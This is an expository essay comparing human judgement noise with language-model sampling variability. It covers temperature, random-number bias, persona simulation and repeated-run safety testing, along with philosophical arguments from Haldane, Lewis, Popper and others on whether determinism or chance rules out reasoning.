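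For numerical answers, the variance within each person adds to the variance between people. Suppose each person's judgements vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 12 points, and those averages differ between people with a standard deviation of 16. If many people answer once each, their answers will have a standard deviation of 20, because the variances sum to 400 (144 + 256). A model whose runs have a standard deviation of 12 varies as much as one person, but has only 36% of the crowd's variance.

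Most experiments compare answers from many people instead of asking one person repeatedly, because people remember a question they have already answered. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, wrote a profile of each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as if they were that person. The profile explained 19% of the variance in the real answers. The models' answers differed between profiles 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as people's did. But when GPT-5-mini answered again with the same profile, the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance that the profiles left unexplained in people.

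Each person answered only once, so the unexplained variance combines lasting differences between people who share a profile with day-to-day changes in each person. The model's run-to-run variance is about 10% of the total variance in the human answers. One person would be as variable as the model if day-to-day changes also made up 10% of that total, and about five times as variable if they made up half, the most that Suchecki and Florès allow for.

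Other kinds of data don't fill this gap. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) analysed psychological characteristics of people's posts and attributed 72–74% of the variance to changes within each person. But people write posts in different situations, so that figure includes much more than changes in a person's answer to the same question.

*CogGym* (2026) also compares models with a crowd. At a temperature of 1.0, repeated runs mostly gave the same response and recovered only a fraction of the variability across people, even when the model matched the average human answer reasonably well. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) found a similar gap in two economic tasks, an auction and a problem in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. According to a summary of this work, Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable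 Decisions*, the models repeated their decisions far more consistently than people did but reacted more sharply to small changes in the situation. Repeated runs of one prompt would not reveal this sensitivity.

### Why temperature is not noise in a judgement

Raising a model's temperature may not make it vary the way people do, because temperature acts only after the model has scored the possible next tokens, while much of the noise in people seems to enter earlier. In the card task, noise built up as participants added evidence, and in choices between gambles it seemed to enter before the final comparison.

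Psychologists do use a "temperature" of their own, which is easy to confuse with a language model's. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard model of how people choose between slot machines. It uses the softmax formula, but replaces the tokens' scores with the payouts a person expects, and 1/*T* with a number *β*, the "inverse temperature". In this model, someone with a *β* of 0.1 who expects 60 points from one machine and 50 from the other will choose the first 73% of the time.

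In a language model, training determines how the tokens' scores depend on expected payouts. Suppose that when one machine's expected payout is ten points higher, its token's score is 5 higher. At a token temperature of 1, the model picks that machine 99.3% of the time, and a psychologist who fitted the formula would find a *β* of 0.5. Another model at the same token temperature could have a *β* of 0.05. The token temperature alone therefore doesn't determine how noisy a model's decisions are.

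Temperature also affects the choice of every token. In a long answer, some draws change only the wording, while one early draw may change the reasoning and with it the conclusion. The same temperature can therefore make conclusions vary much more in some cases than in others, depending on the question and on how much the model writes before concluding.

Sometimes even the highest available temperature is too low to produce the requested variation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tests, the leading token's score was more than 14 above the next token's. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2, at which the second token would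 appear about once in 1,100 calls.

### Random draws with a settled answer

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, asked whether models' decisions vary just because their tokens do. Earlier researchers had assumed so when they used a chain of questions to find out what a model expects of coins. In one version, they tell the model that a coin landed heads in, say, 7 of 10 flips and ask it to predict the number of heads in 100. If it predicts 70, a computer simulates ten flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the model gets the new count, and the cycle repeats.

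If each prediction were a random sample from what the model considers plausible, the chain would eventually settle into the model's prior expectations, whatever the first count was. Chains of this kind had ended with coins that always or never land heads, which seemed to mean that models expect such coins. Cui and Yu noticed that a fixed rule gives the same result. If the model always multiplies the count by ten, the chain drifts until it reaches 0 or 10 heads and stays there. A chain that starts at 7 has a 70% chance of ending at 10, and one that starts at 3 has a 30% chance. The final results therefore depend on the starting count, which gives a way to detect the rule.

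Cui and Yu tested six models from 2024 at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as the fixed rule predicts. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same distribution from every starting point, which Cui and Yu take as a sign of stochastic decisions. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 2B each ended at one extreme, probably because they applied the rule but GPT-4o avoided predicting no heads and Gemma 2 2B avoided predicting all heads. On a second task, estimating how long a man of a given age will live, the chains of all six models ended in distributions that did not depend on their starting points.

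The test is better at detecting fixed rules than at ruling them out. A model that always added one imaginary head and one imaginary tail would turn 7 heads out of 10 into 8 out of 12 and predict 67. Its chain would never get stuck at 0 or 10, so it would also stop depending on its starting point, even though the model always gave the same answer to the same question. Cui and Yu accept that such cases are possible but think they usually reflect genuine prior expectations. A direct check is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations.

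### Random numbers and coin flips

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, then did the same with five other models. Fair draws would produce about 87 different numbers, and the most frequent would make up about 3% of the answers.

| Model | Most frequent number | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
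| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4's answers varied far more than GPT-4o's, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number every time, so newer models' answers are not reliably more varied. For a coin flip, GPT-4o answered heads 85% of the time.

People also favour certain numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites a pooled analysis by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka in which 1,770 people gave the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9, and 28.4% said 7. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 10 and got 7 in 97% of calls. The ranges differ slightly, but the model's answers clearly varied much less than people's.

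The narrowness comes largely from training. Ansari calculated the exact probability that a model gives each number, rather than sampling its answers. In 15 open models with a usable earlier version to compare, the probabilities were less even after *instruction tuning*, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. For numbers from 1 to 30, making Gemma 3 4B's probabilities perfectly even would have meant moving 13.5% of the total before tuning and 96.6% after. When Ansari made the tuned model begin its reply with "Answer:", it gave 17 practically every time.

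Jang and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models can often describe a distribution they can't draw from. GPT-4o, for example, gave the correct probabilities in the 70/30 task when asked. In *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), models drew 100 samples for each of 448 problems, such as the number of failed parts in an inspection. A statistical test compared these samples with draws from the correct distribution. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, while Qwen 3.5 2B, a much smaller open model, passed on 18%. No model passed 40%. Letting models reason first helped somewhat. No people took the test, so it compares models with chance, not with human variation.

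Separate calls to a model also differ from a series of answers in one sitting, where earlier answers become inputs to later ones. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, model people's tendency to pick a number more often the longer it has gone unused. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people asked to say random heights moved in small steps and kept going up or down for too long. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 a similar task and found that it repeated numbers less often than people did.

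When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list 20 coin flips in one reply, it tended to alternate heads and tails. The proportions were close to even, but ten such lists had almost the same order, so the model seems to have constructed a sequence that looks random rather than drawn one at random. A person asked repeatedly for a random number would probably not keep saying 42, because they would remember having said it, but a model that starts each call afresh has no memory of its earlier answers.

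### Probability judgements and gathering evidence

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged the candidates' chances in several states just before the 2020 presidential election. They gave GPT-5 each participant's age, gender, education and state, and asked it the same 78 questions at a temperature of 1.0.

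People committed the conjunction fallacy in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did in 18.8%. People rated the combination as more likely than each of the two events, not just one, in 37% of their errors, but GPT-5 did so in only 0.5% of its errors. Noise that affects each judgement separately would sometimes produce this more extreme error, so the difference suggests that GPT-5's mistakes come mostly from a consistent rule.

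When people estimated Trump's and Biden's chances of winning the same state, the sum of the two estimates differed from 100% by about 25 points on average. For GPT-5, the average difference was 0.004 points. The study's design may partly explain this gap. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, so it could have subtracted Trump's figure from 100 to get Biden's. It had also learned about the 2020 election in training, and the researchers could only ask it to answer as if it didn't know the result.

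Each simulated participant answered once, so the study doesn't measure how much GPT-5 varies between runs. GPT-5's answers varied less from profile to profile than the real participants' answers did from person to person.

Zhang and colleagues compared how people and six language models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, choose between slot machines. In a simple task, 45 people chose between two machines with fixed average payouts, ten times per game. In a harder one, 31 people chose among four machines 300 times while the average payouts drifted. The researchers estimated how often each player departed from the machine with the highest expected payout, separating *directed exploration*, which favours less familiar machines, from *random exploration*, which doesn't.

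In the simple task, models that reasoned before answering used about as much directed and random exploration as people. In the harder task, they did not use directed exploration effectively, although some reached total payouts comparable to people's. "Random" here means any choice that the fitted formula doesn't explain. Wang and Wilson found that part of such variation recurs when the same game is repeated, but this comparison can't show how much would recur in people or in models.

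Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, separated gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. Players had four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time while the others showed red half the time. They pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three unavailable in any round, and then had to identify the 90% button. Seeing red on a button's first press raises the chance that it is the 90% button from 25% to 37.5%, and seeing green cuts it to about 6%.

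Fifty people took part, and each model played at least 1,400 games. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, were both right about 61% of the time, while the top quarter of people did about 7 points better. The researchers then calculated how often each player would have been right if they had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence they collected. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions, and some models surpassed people, but it only slightly improved their choice of which buttons to press. These results measure how good the decisions were, not how much they varied, since a model could make the same mistake in every run. They do show that a model's resemblance to people depends on whether it reasons before it answers and on which part of the task is compared.

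Newer models also differ from people. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, asked 914 people and 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 11 questions from research on cognitive biases. They trained a standard program to tell the two groups apart and tested it each time on a model it had not seen. Given one person and one model, it rated the model as more likely to be artificial 99.3% of the time on average, and three questions were enough for this. The program could have used differences in typical answers as well as in how much answers varied, so its success does not show that the newest models vary less than people.

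### What replay makes possible

Researchers can also examine variation more closely in models than in people. An engineer who saves a model's weights, its *context* (the text it has received and written so far) and the seed can reproduce an answer exactly, provided the server also repeats the arithmetic. The engineer can then change one word of the question, keep everything else the same and see what difference it makes. They can also stop the model halfway through its reasoning and continue from that point with 100 different seeds. If all 100 runs reach the same conclusion, the random draws after that point made no difference to it.

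A psychologist who changes one word of a question has to ask different people or ask the same person later, so more than the word changes. Outside users of a commercial model usually lack the weights and the random seed, so they can't replay a response exactly either. But they can start as many new conversations as they like, and if the service keeps no memory between them, earlier questions won't affect later answers.

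Replay also makes it possible to predict a model's answer perfectly by running a copy first. Predicting a person would require a full description of their brain, and chaos could soon make even a very good description useless. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for this at every scale, from molecules to societies. In one experiment, retinas responded predictably or chaotically depending on how fast a light flashed. Below nine flashes a second, each flash produced the same response. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it became chaotic.

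During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's large-scale electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the activity a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three to five seconds. For normal brain activity, researchers disagree about whether recordings of this large-scale electrical activity show chaos or noise.

Chaos also affects whether anyone could control a person. To steer a chaotic system, a controller must correct errors before they grow, using signals of the same kind as the disturbances that cause them. If disturbances grow from single molecules up to behaviour, some corrections would have to reach individual molecules inside the brain. But if they average out at some level between molecules and behaviour, signals from outside might be enough. AI Impacts thinks disturbances probably do grow from molecules to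 behaviour in some parts of the brain at some times, but says this is hard to demonstrate.

It concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain, but it rejects the strong claim that human behaviour is wholly unpredictable.

### How many runs a test needs

The same variation matters when testing whether a model is safe to use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question in 1% of runs at its normal temperature. A tester who sets the temperature to zero will see only one answer, apart from small differences from rounding. If that answer is harmless, repeating the test will probably never reveal the dangerous one.

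If the tester uses the normal temperature and a new seed each time, the chance of missing the failure in *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ. One run has a 1% chance of showing it, 100 runs have a 63% chance, and 299 runs have a 95% chance. For a failure rate of *p*, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* runs, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000. Rates this low matter when many people use a model, because a million answers at this rate would include about 100 failures.

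Seeing a failure is easier than measuring how often it occurs. A tester needs about 2,300 runs each of the old and new versions of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, using the usual test at the 5% level. Each run must also use a different seed, since repeating one seed 300 times amounts to a single test. Even then, the runs cover only one wording of the question, so they could miss a failure that another wording triggers.

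Rare errors are harder to measure in people than in language models. A tester can find a fixed model's error rate by asking it the same question many times, but asking one person the same question 300 times would mostly measure their memory and patience. Asking 300 people once each doesn't show how often any one person makes the mistake, because an overall error rate of 1% could mean that everyone makes it occasionally or that one person in 100 always makes it.

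Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that developers should stop treating identical outputs as the main goal. They say a model defines a probability for every possible answer, so a test that uses only one answer per question discards most of the information. In their experiments, single deterministic runs underestimated how often models failed on reworded instructions and gave rare dangerous answers. Some abilities that appeared under repeated sampling also seemed to vanish when the model always took the most likely token.

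They also point to methods that need variation. In *self-consistency*, a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is used. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If all five attempts are identical, voting is no more accurate than a single attempt.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. *Bitwise determinism* means that repeated runs match down to the last digit. *Distributional reproducibility* means that the proportions of different answers stay stable, and *semantic stability* means that the meaning of the answers stays stable. They would prioritize the last two, but they accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for finding bugs, checking new versions of software and some scientific audits.

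The argument is convincing against judging a model by one run at temperature zero, but not against making runs repeatable. On a deterministic server, a tester could still sample at a normal temperature with 300 different seeds, then replay the three answers that went wrong. Self-consistency works just as well with pseudo-random draws. If users will only use the model at temperature zero, that is also the right setting for the test, although testers still need to vary the questions.

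Joshi and colleagues' experiments suggest that repeated sampling reveals failures and abilities that may not appear in a single run. This is narrower than their claim that variability is the heart of artificial cognition. Repeated sampling also shows only what the model would do. In Jang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time it was asked for a random number, so we would probably learn little from 300 runs about which random numbers people choose.

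## Whether determinism or chance rules out reasoning

Some people conclude that language models can't reason because chance affects which words they produce. Others have argued that people couldn't reason if physical causes fixed all their thoughts. If both were right, nothing could reason, because every physical process is either deterministic or partly a matter of chance.

### Choosing words by probability

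The argument against language models is short:

1. A language model picks each word by a random draw.
2. Reasoning is not a matter of chance.
3. Therefore a language model does not reason.

Language models normally pick their words by pseudo-random draws. If those draws stopped a model from reasoning, setting its temperature to zero would make it reason. But that would change only the last step, picking a token from the scores, and leave its weights the same.

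Some methods that mathematicians trust also depend on random choices. One is the Miller–Rabin test, which computers use to find the large primes needed for encryption. To test an odd number *n*, a program halves *n* − 1 until it reaches an odd number, picks a random base between 1 and *n* − 1, and raises the base to that odd power. It then squares the result one time fewer than it halved. After raising the base to the power, and after each squaring, it keeps only the remainder on division by *n*. If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1.

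For example, 25 is not prime. Halving 24 three times gives 3, so the program cubes the base and then squares the result twice. Base 2 gives the remainders 8, 14 and 21, which prove that 25 is not prime. Base 7 gives 18 and then 24, so 25 passes that round. It passes with only four of the 24 possible bases (1, 7, 18 and 24).

For any odd number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the bases fail to show that it isn't. If the program picks a new random base for each of 20 rounds, the chance that such a number passes them all is at most 1/4²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. A prime always passes. For numbers below about 18 billion billion, the program doesn't need random draws, because twelve fixed bases, the primes from 2 to 37, are enough to detect every number that isn't prime. It would be strange to say the program has good grounds for its verdict with the fixed bases but not with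 the random ones.

A majority vote can be reliable even when chance also affects whether each answer is right, as in self-consistency. If three solvers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 21 solvers, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Voting helps only if each solver is right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

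Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on how its author came up with the steps, so others can check it without knowing how it was found. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent, a value calculated from a grid of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs also have versions written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

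A valid proof could in principle be a lucky guess, which would not count as reasoning. But a model that chose each symbol with equal probability from a set of 100 would produce a particular 1,000-symbol proof about once in 10²⁰⁰⁰ attempts. To find proofs at all, a model must strongly favour steps that lead towards a proof.

A more serious objection is that people weigh reasons, while a model only predicts which word is likely to come next. But this objection is about how the model arrives at its probabilities, and it would apply equally to a model at temperature zero. Prediction can also involve reasoning, since predicting the last line of an unfamiliar proof may require working out what follows from the lines before it. And if the sampling account of human judgement is right, people also reach conclusions by drawing examples.

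### What a random element adds to a machine

Turing discussed computers with a "random element", which might be instructed to throw a die and store the result. Some people described such machines as having free will, though Turing would not use the phrase himself. He thought a random element was useful mainly for searching. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, a machine can start at 51 and work upwards until it reaches 81, on its 31st attempt. It can also pick numbers at random, which takes about 149 attempts on average but doesn't require it to keep a record of the numbers it has tried. The machine checks each number in the same way with either method, so it never accepts a wrong answer.

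In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues considered whether a random element lets a machine compute anything that no ordinary program can, and found that a fair coin does not.

Suppose a coin-tossing machine has a better than even chance of printing a particular endless list of numbers. An ordinary program can print the same list by simulating the machine on every possible sequence of tosses, a few tosses further each time, and printing a number once the sequences that produce it have a combined probability of more than one half. Every number on the list eventually passes this threshold because every successful run prints it, and no other number does because only unsuccessful runs print it.

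The result also holds for a machine that succeeds only one time in a hundred. There must be some opening series of tosses after which it succeeds more than half the time, and an ordinary program can have that series built in.

An ordinary program that simulates a coin-tossing one may take far longer, because following every sequence of 40 tosses means about a trillion runs. A coin can therefore save time without adding to what a machine can eventually compute. The exception is a biased coin whose exact bias no program could calculate, because a machine could estimate that bias by counting heads. The first ten binary digits would take a few million tosses, and each further digit would take four times as many as the one before.

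This result is about machines with sharply separate states, so it doesn't settle whether a program could model a person. Turing noted that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills someone a year later, and that small errors don't grow like this in a digital computer.

In an online exchange about chaos in the brain, one participant doubted that a complicated deterministic program with a simple random number generator could model a human well. Engineers ensure that a computer's bits don't depend on microscopic fluctuations, but a brain may have no level at which such fluctuations stop mattering. The other participant replied that people can invent quantum mechanics because their brains run procedures suited to learning, and that chaos may accompany these procedures without being why they work.

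They may have been talking about different kinds of model. A program probably can't predict what a particular person will say next month, for the same reason that a weather model can't forecast a particular afternoon next year. But a weather model can give a realistic range of afternoons, and a program with a random number generator might give a realistic range of answers. Terada and Toyoizumi's chaotic network kept almost the same proportions after a small disturbance.

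The doubter's best point was that neurons might do something that chips can only imitate slowly, just as ordinary computers are very slow at imitating quantum computers. Neither participant identified such a process, so this remains a possibility without evidence. If it were true, a program would need more time to do what a brain does, but that would have little to do with randomness.

### Causes and reasons

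The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a well-known version of the argument that physical causes leave no room for reasons. In a passage from 1927, which Reppert quotes in *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. If thought is only a by-product of matter, the motions of atoms in a person's brain wholly determine that person's beliefs.
2. If the motions of atoms wholly determine someone's beliefs, that person has no reason to suppose that the beliefs are true.
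3. One of those beliefs is that brains consist of atoms, so the theory destroys the grounds for believing it.

Of beliefs that arise in this way, he wrote: "They may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically."

The philosopher Karl Popper traced the idea back to Epicurus in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* (1977). Epicurus held that people who say everything happens by necessity cannot criticise those who deny it, because on their own view the denial also happens by necessity. Popper suggested that this may have been Epicurus's main argument for his theory that atoms sometimes swerve.

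A random swerve in the atoms' motion would not answer Haldane's complaint, though, because a random motion is no more a reason for a belief than a determined one. If his argument worked, it would count against every purely physical account of thought, deterministic or not.

Haldane later changed his mind. In *Why I am a Materialist* (1940), he recalled wondering what guarantee he had that his thoughts were logical if they depended on chemical processes in his brain. He said that reading Engels and Lenin had solved his difficulties, but, as Reppert notes, he didn't rebut his earlier argument. He withdrew it in the 1954 article "I Repent an Error". According to a summary that Reppert quotes, Haldane's reason was that computers obey the laws of physics and also conform fully to the laws of logic.

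A small program for the beekeeper problem shows how a machine can reach a correct answer when electrical signals determine its every step. A person either is or isn't an artist, a beekeeper and a chemist, which makes eight kinds of person. Each kind either exists or doesn't, which makes 256 possible situations. The program checks them all and keeps the 16 in which there are beekeepers, no artist keeps bees and every beekeeper is a chemist. In eight of these, some artist is a chemist, so the program rejects the popular conclusion that no artist is a chemist. In all 16, some chemist is not an artist, so it accepts that conclusion.

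Popper agreed that computers refute the argument as Haldane stated it, but thought he could repair it. People designed computers to follow logic, and a computer that makes a logical mistake falls short of some standard. Popper argued that this standard cannot be physical, because two computers with entirely different parts can follow the same logic, while a tiny physical fault can stop one of two nearly identical computers from following it. Validity also cannot simply mean usefulness, because a valid inference can lead from a useful theory to "1 = 1", which is true but uninformative. He concluded that materialism might be true but that rational argument could not support it.

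If Popper is right that there are abstract standards of logic, that would be a problem for the view that only physical things exist, but not for determinism. Someone can believe both that logical standards are abstract and that each step in a brain follows from the one before, just as a bridge can be a whole number of metres long although numbers are abstract.

The writer C. S. Lewis quoted Haldane's argument in *Miracles* (1947), and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised Lewis's own version at a debate in Oxford in February 1948. Smilde's *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (2011) compares their texts. Lewis had argued that nobody could trust a thought fully explained by "irrational causes". Anscombe answered that most natural causes are *non-rational* rather than irrational. If a fever makes someone believe that the neighbours are plotting, there is reason to doubt the belief, because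 fevers often produce false beliefs. Chemical events in nerve cells lie behind true and false beliefs alike, so finding them behind a belief is no reason to doubt it.

Lewis accepted the criticism and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. The new version relies on two meanings of "because", which Philosophy Now's *Reason as a Universal Constant* illustrates with Lewis's own examples. If we say Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday, we give the cause of his illness. If we say he must be ill because he has not got up yet and is normally an early riser, we give a ground for believing that he is ill, though staying in bed did not make him ill.

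*Lewis on Naturalism* breaks the revised argument into steps. Naturalism is the view that nature is all there is. Nobody can know that naturalism is true unless human inference is generally reasonable. Human inference is not generally reasonable if whether people have good grounds has no causal influence on what they infer. The argument also needs the claim that grounds have no such influence if naturalism is true. If all three claims are true, nobody can know that naturalism is true.

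Lewis's argument is weakest in its claim that natural causes leave grounds without influence. When somebody changes a premise of the beekeeper problem so that a conclusion no longer follows, the program stops accepting the conclusion. The logical relation between premises and conclusion helps explain why the program's electrical signals lead to that result, because programmers arranged the signals to match the relation and would have corrected the program if the two hadn't matched. A defender of Lewis could object that only the signals have an influence, but that would leave out why the signals are arranged as they are.

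Evolution and learning may have arranged the signals in a brain somewhat as a programmer would. Lewis rejected natural selection, experience and daily practice as explanations of reasoning. One difficulty is that evolution favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. But evolution and learning have to explain only the reasoning people are capable of, which is far from perfect, as the 1978 students' mistakes show.

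Anscombe thought the rewritten chapter was better but saw much to criticise. In 1981 she wrote that Lewis's question about the connection between the grounds for a belief and its "actual occurrence" still had no answer. The syllogism program provides an answer for one very simple case. The question remains open for people, and it would be just as hard to answer if chance helped cause their beliefs.

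### Whether meaning needs unpredictability

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that meaning requires indeterminism, because if everything is predetermined, meaning cannot affect what a system does. They observe that large language models give varying answers even at fixed settings, because the network amplifies rounding errors. Since nobody can repeat such a run exactly, they suggest that these models may be closer than ordinary software to living things and to genuine understanding.

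The claim about meaning is mistaken because a premise can make a difference to an answer without leaving the outcome open. A premise makes a difference if changing it changes the answer. Changing a premise can change the syllogism program's answer, even though the program always gives the same answer to the same problem.

Adding randomness can even make an answer depend less on the evidence. The threshold unit described earlier answers A 84% of the time when the evidence is 1 and 16% of the time when it is −1. Without its fluctuation, the figures would be 100% and 0%.

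Karelin and colleagues accept that indeterminism alone is not enough and propose a test. A system must be unpredictable, its responses must still be meaningful and suited to the context, and its randomness must have a constructive role. The randomness has no such role if removing it would not change the system's behaviour.

Language models seem to fail this test as far as rounding is concerned. When Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation with batch-invariant computation, the model could still write about Feynman. Karelin and colleagues thought complete determinism might be impractical for the most advanced models because it slows them down, but Qi and colleagues' method caused almost no slowdown.

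The test is useful only if it measures whether the system loses an ability when the randomness is removed. Removing it did change the model's behaviour, since its answers no longer varied. But if any change in behaviour counted, any random fault in a machine, such as a loose wire, would pass the test.

The random draws that pick the tokens are more plausibly constructive, because they let a model produce several attempts at a problem. Karelin and colleagues also mention programs that evolve through random mutations, and robot controllers that became more robust because researchers added noise during training. Variation is useful in all these cases, but making it unrepeatable would add nothing, since a pseudo-random generator can supply the variation and anyone who has the seed can repeat the run.

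They also point out that language models became indeterministic at about the same time as the latest improvements in their performance. Developers were then making the models larger and spreading the calculations across more processors, which would explain both changes.

They also argue that living things are precarious. An ordinary program can start again from a saved copy, so nothing is at stake for it, and some researchers think this prevents it from having values or meanings. An operator can still restart a language model from its saved weights and context, even if randomness makes it write something different the second time. So whether meaning requires something to be at stake is a separate question from whether it requires chance.

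### Deterministic at root and therefore alike

Even if determinism doesn't rule out reasoning, someone might take it as a reason to think that people and models reason alike. Miessler (2024), in *The Link Between Free Will and LLM Denial*, suspects that people who say language models can't reason believe, perhaps unconsciously, in a kind of free will that is neither determined nor random. Miessler argues that without that kind of free will, people and models are both processors that turn an input and a current state into an output. Since people can reason even though they are processors, Miessler thinks the only remaining question is whether models can draw conclusions, solve problems and make decisions, and says they obviously can.

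Miessler is right that being mechanical doesn't rule out reasoning. Anyone who says a model cannot reason because it only multiplies numbers has to explain why a brain can, when it only passes electrical and chemical signals between cells. Miessler also claims that people are practically deterministic because quantum randomness disappears at large scales. This is less certain, because unreliable synapses and chaotic networks may amplify small fluctuations enough to affect behaviour.

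But even if people and models were both fully deterministic, they would share that property with Turing's wheel, which also turns an input and a state into an output. Determinism settles little about whether a system reasons. For example, one deterministic program could answer syllogisms by searching for counterexamples, as described above, and another could look up the correct answer to each of the 64 forms in a table. Both would get a perfect score on the test that the 1978 students took.

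If someone adds a premise to the beekeeper problem, that no chemist is a dentist, and asks what follows about beekeepers and dentists, the table has no row for the question. The searching program needs only a fourth property. It then has 16 kinds of person and 65,536 situations to go through, and it will find that no beekeeper is a dentist. Both programs are deterministic and they gave the same answers until then, but only the searching program was working out what followed from the premises.

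Both programs would count as reasoning under Miessler's practical definition, because both draw conclusions and solve problems. Miessler's list of what language models can do includes tasks, such as detecting fraudulent transactions and predicting equipment failures, that simple statistical programs also do, and few people would say those programs reason. Capabilities are the right thing to examine, but the tests have to include cases that a table could not cover.

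Whether two systems are alike at root does not determine whether they are alike at higher levels. Popper's two computers follow the same logic even though their parts are entirely different. A person whose synapses are subject to chance and a program that is not could both solve the beekeeper problem by looking for counterexamples. Emergent chance further weakens the inference from the root to higher levels, since a system with deterministic physics could still have more than one answer open to it at the level of beliefs.

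### Features that do bear on reasoning

Reasoning requires sensitivity to evidence, so conclusions should change when the support for them changes and otherwise stay the same. In the beekeeper problem, the popular conclusion that no artist is a chemist does not follow from the premises, but it would if one premise were reversed so that every chemist is a beekeeper. A reasoner should therefore reject the conclusion in the original problem and accept it in the reversed one. Replacing the beekeepers with sailors throughout should not change either answer.

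A reasoner whose answers vary can do well on this test. Someone who gets each version right 90% of the time is responding to the premises. Someone who accepts the conclusion half the time in both versions is guessing, and someone who always accepts it in both is ignoring the premise, even though their answers are consistent. The test works on both people and language models.

Neither people nor language models are perfectly sensitive to evidence. The order of the cards influenced people's conclusions in the card task, and rewording the instructions made models fail in some of Joshi and colleagues' tests. These are limits on reasoning, and a deterministic system could have either.

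Reasoning also depends on the ability to correct errors. In 1946, in an attack on Lewis's novels that Lewisiana reprints in *A Scientist Strikes Back*, Haldane described how he solved an equation from the theory of mosquito breeding:

7009*X*³ − 7470*X*² − 7801*X* + 516 = 0

Haldane rearranged the equation as *X* = (516 − 7470*X*² + 7009*X*³)/7801. He put a guess into the right-hand side, took the result as his next guess, and repeated the process. Starting from 0.06, he got 0.0629 and eventually 0.06261. Lewis had written that the only way to correct a wrong sum was to go back and find the mistake. Haldane pointed out that, with this method, a small slip corrects itself.

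Each round cuts the error to about a ninth, so the procedure approaches the right answer even from a poor start. If Haldane had misread 0.0629 as 0.0529, the next values would have been 0.0636, 0.0625 and 0.0626. The baker's transformation is also deterministic, but it doubles any error in *x* at every step, so the result eventually no longer reflects the starting point.

Haldane's method also works if chance interferes. If every round added a random error of about 0.001, the guesses would keep varying, but they would stay within a few thousandths of the answer. A slip in copying the equation, however, would lead steadily to the wrong number. To find it, Haldane would have had to put the result back into the original equation and see that it didn't fit.

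People sometimes correct their own mistakes without being told about them, as the 1978 students did. Language models may do something similar when they reason at length before answering. Such reasoning improved models' conclusions in Guiomar and colleagues' button task, but the experiment measured only the final answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from models noticing their own errors.
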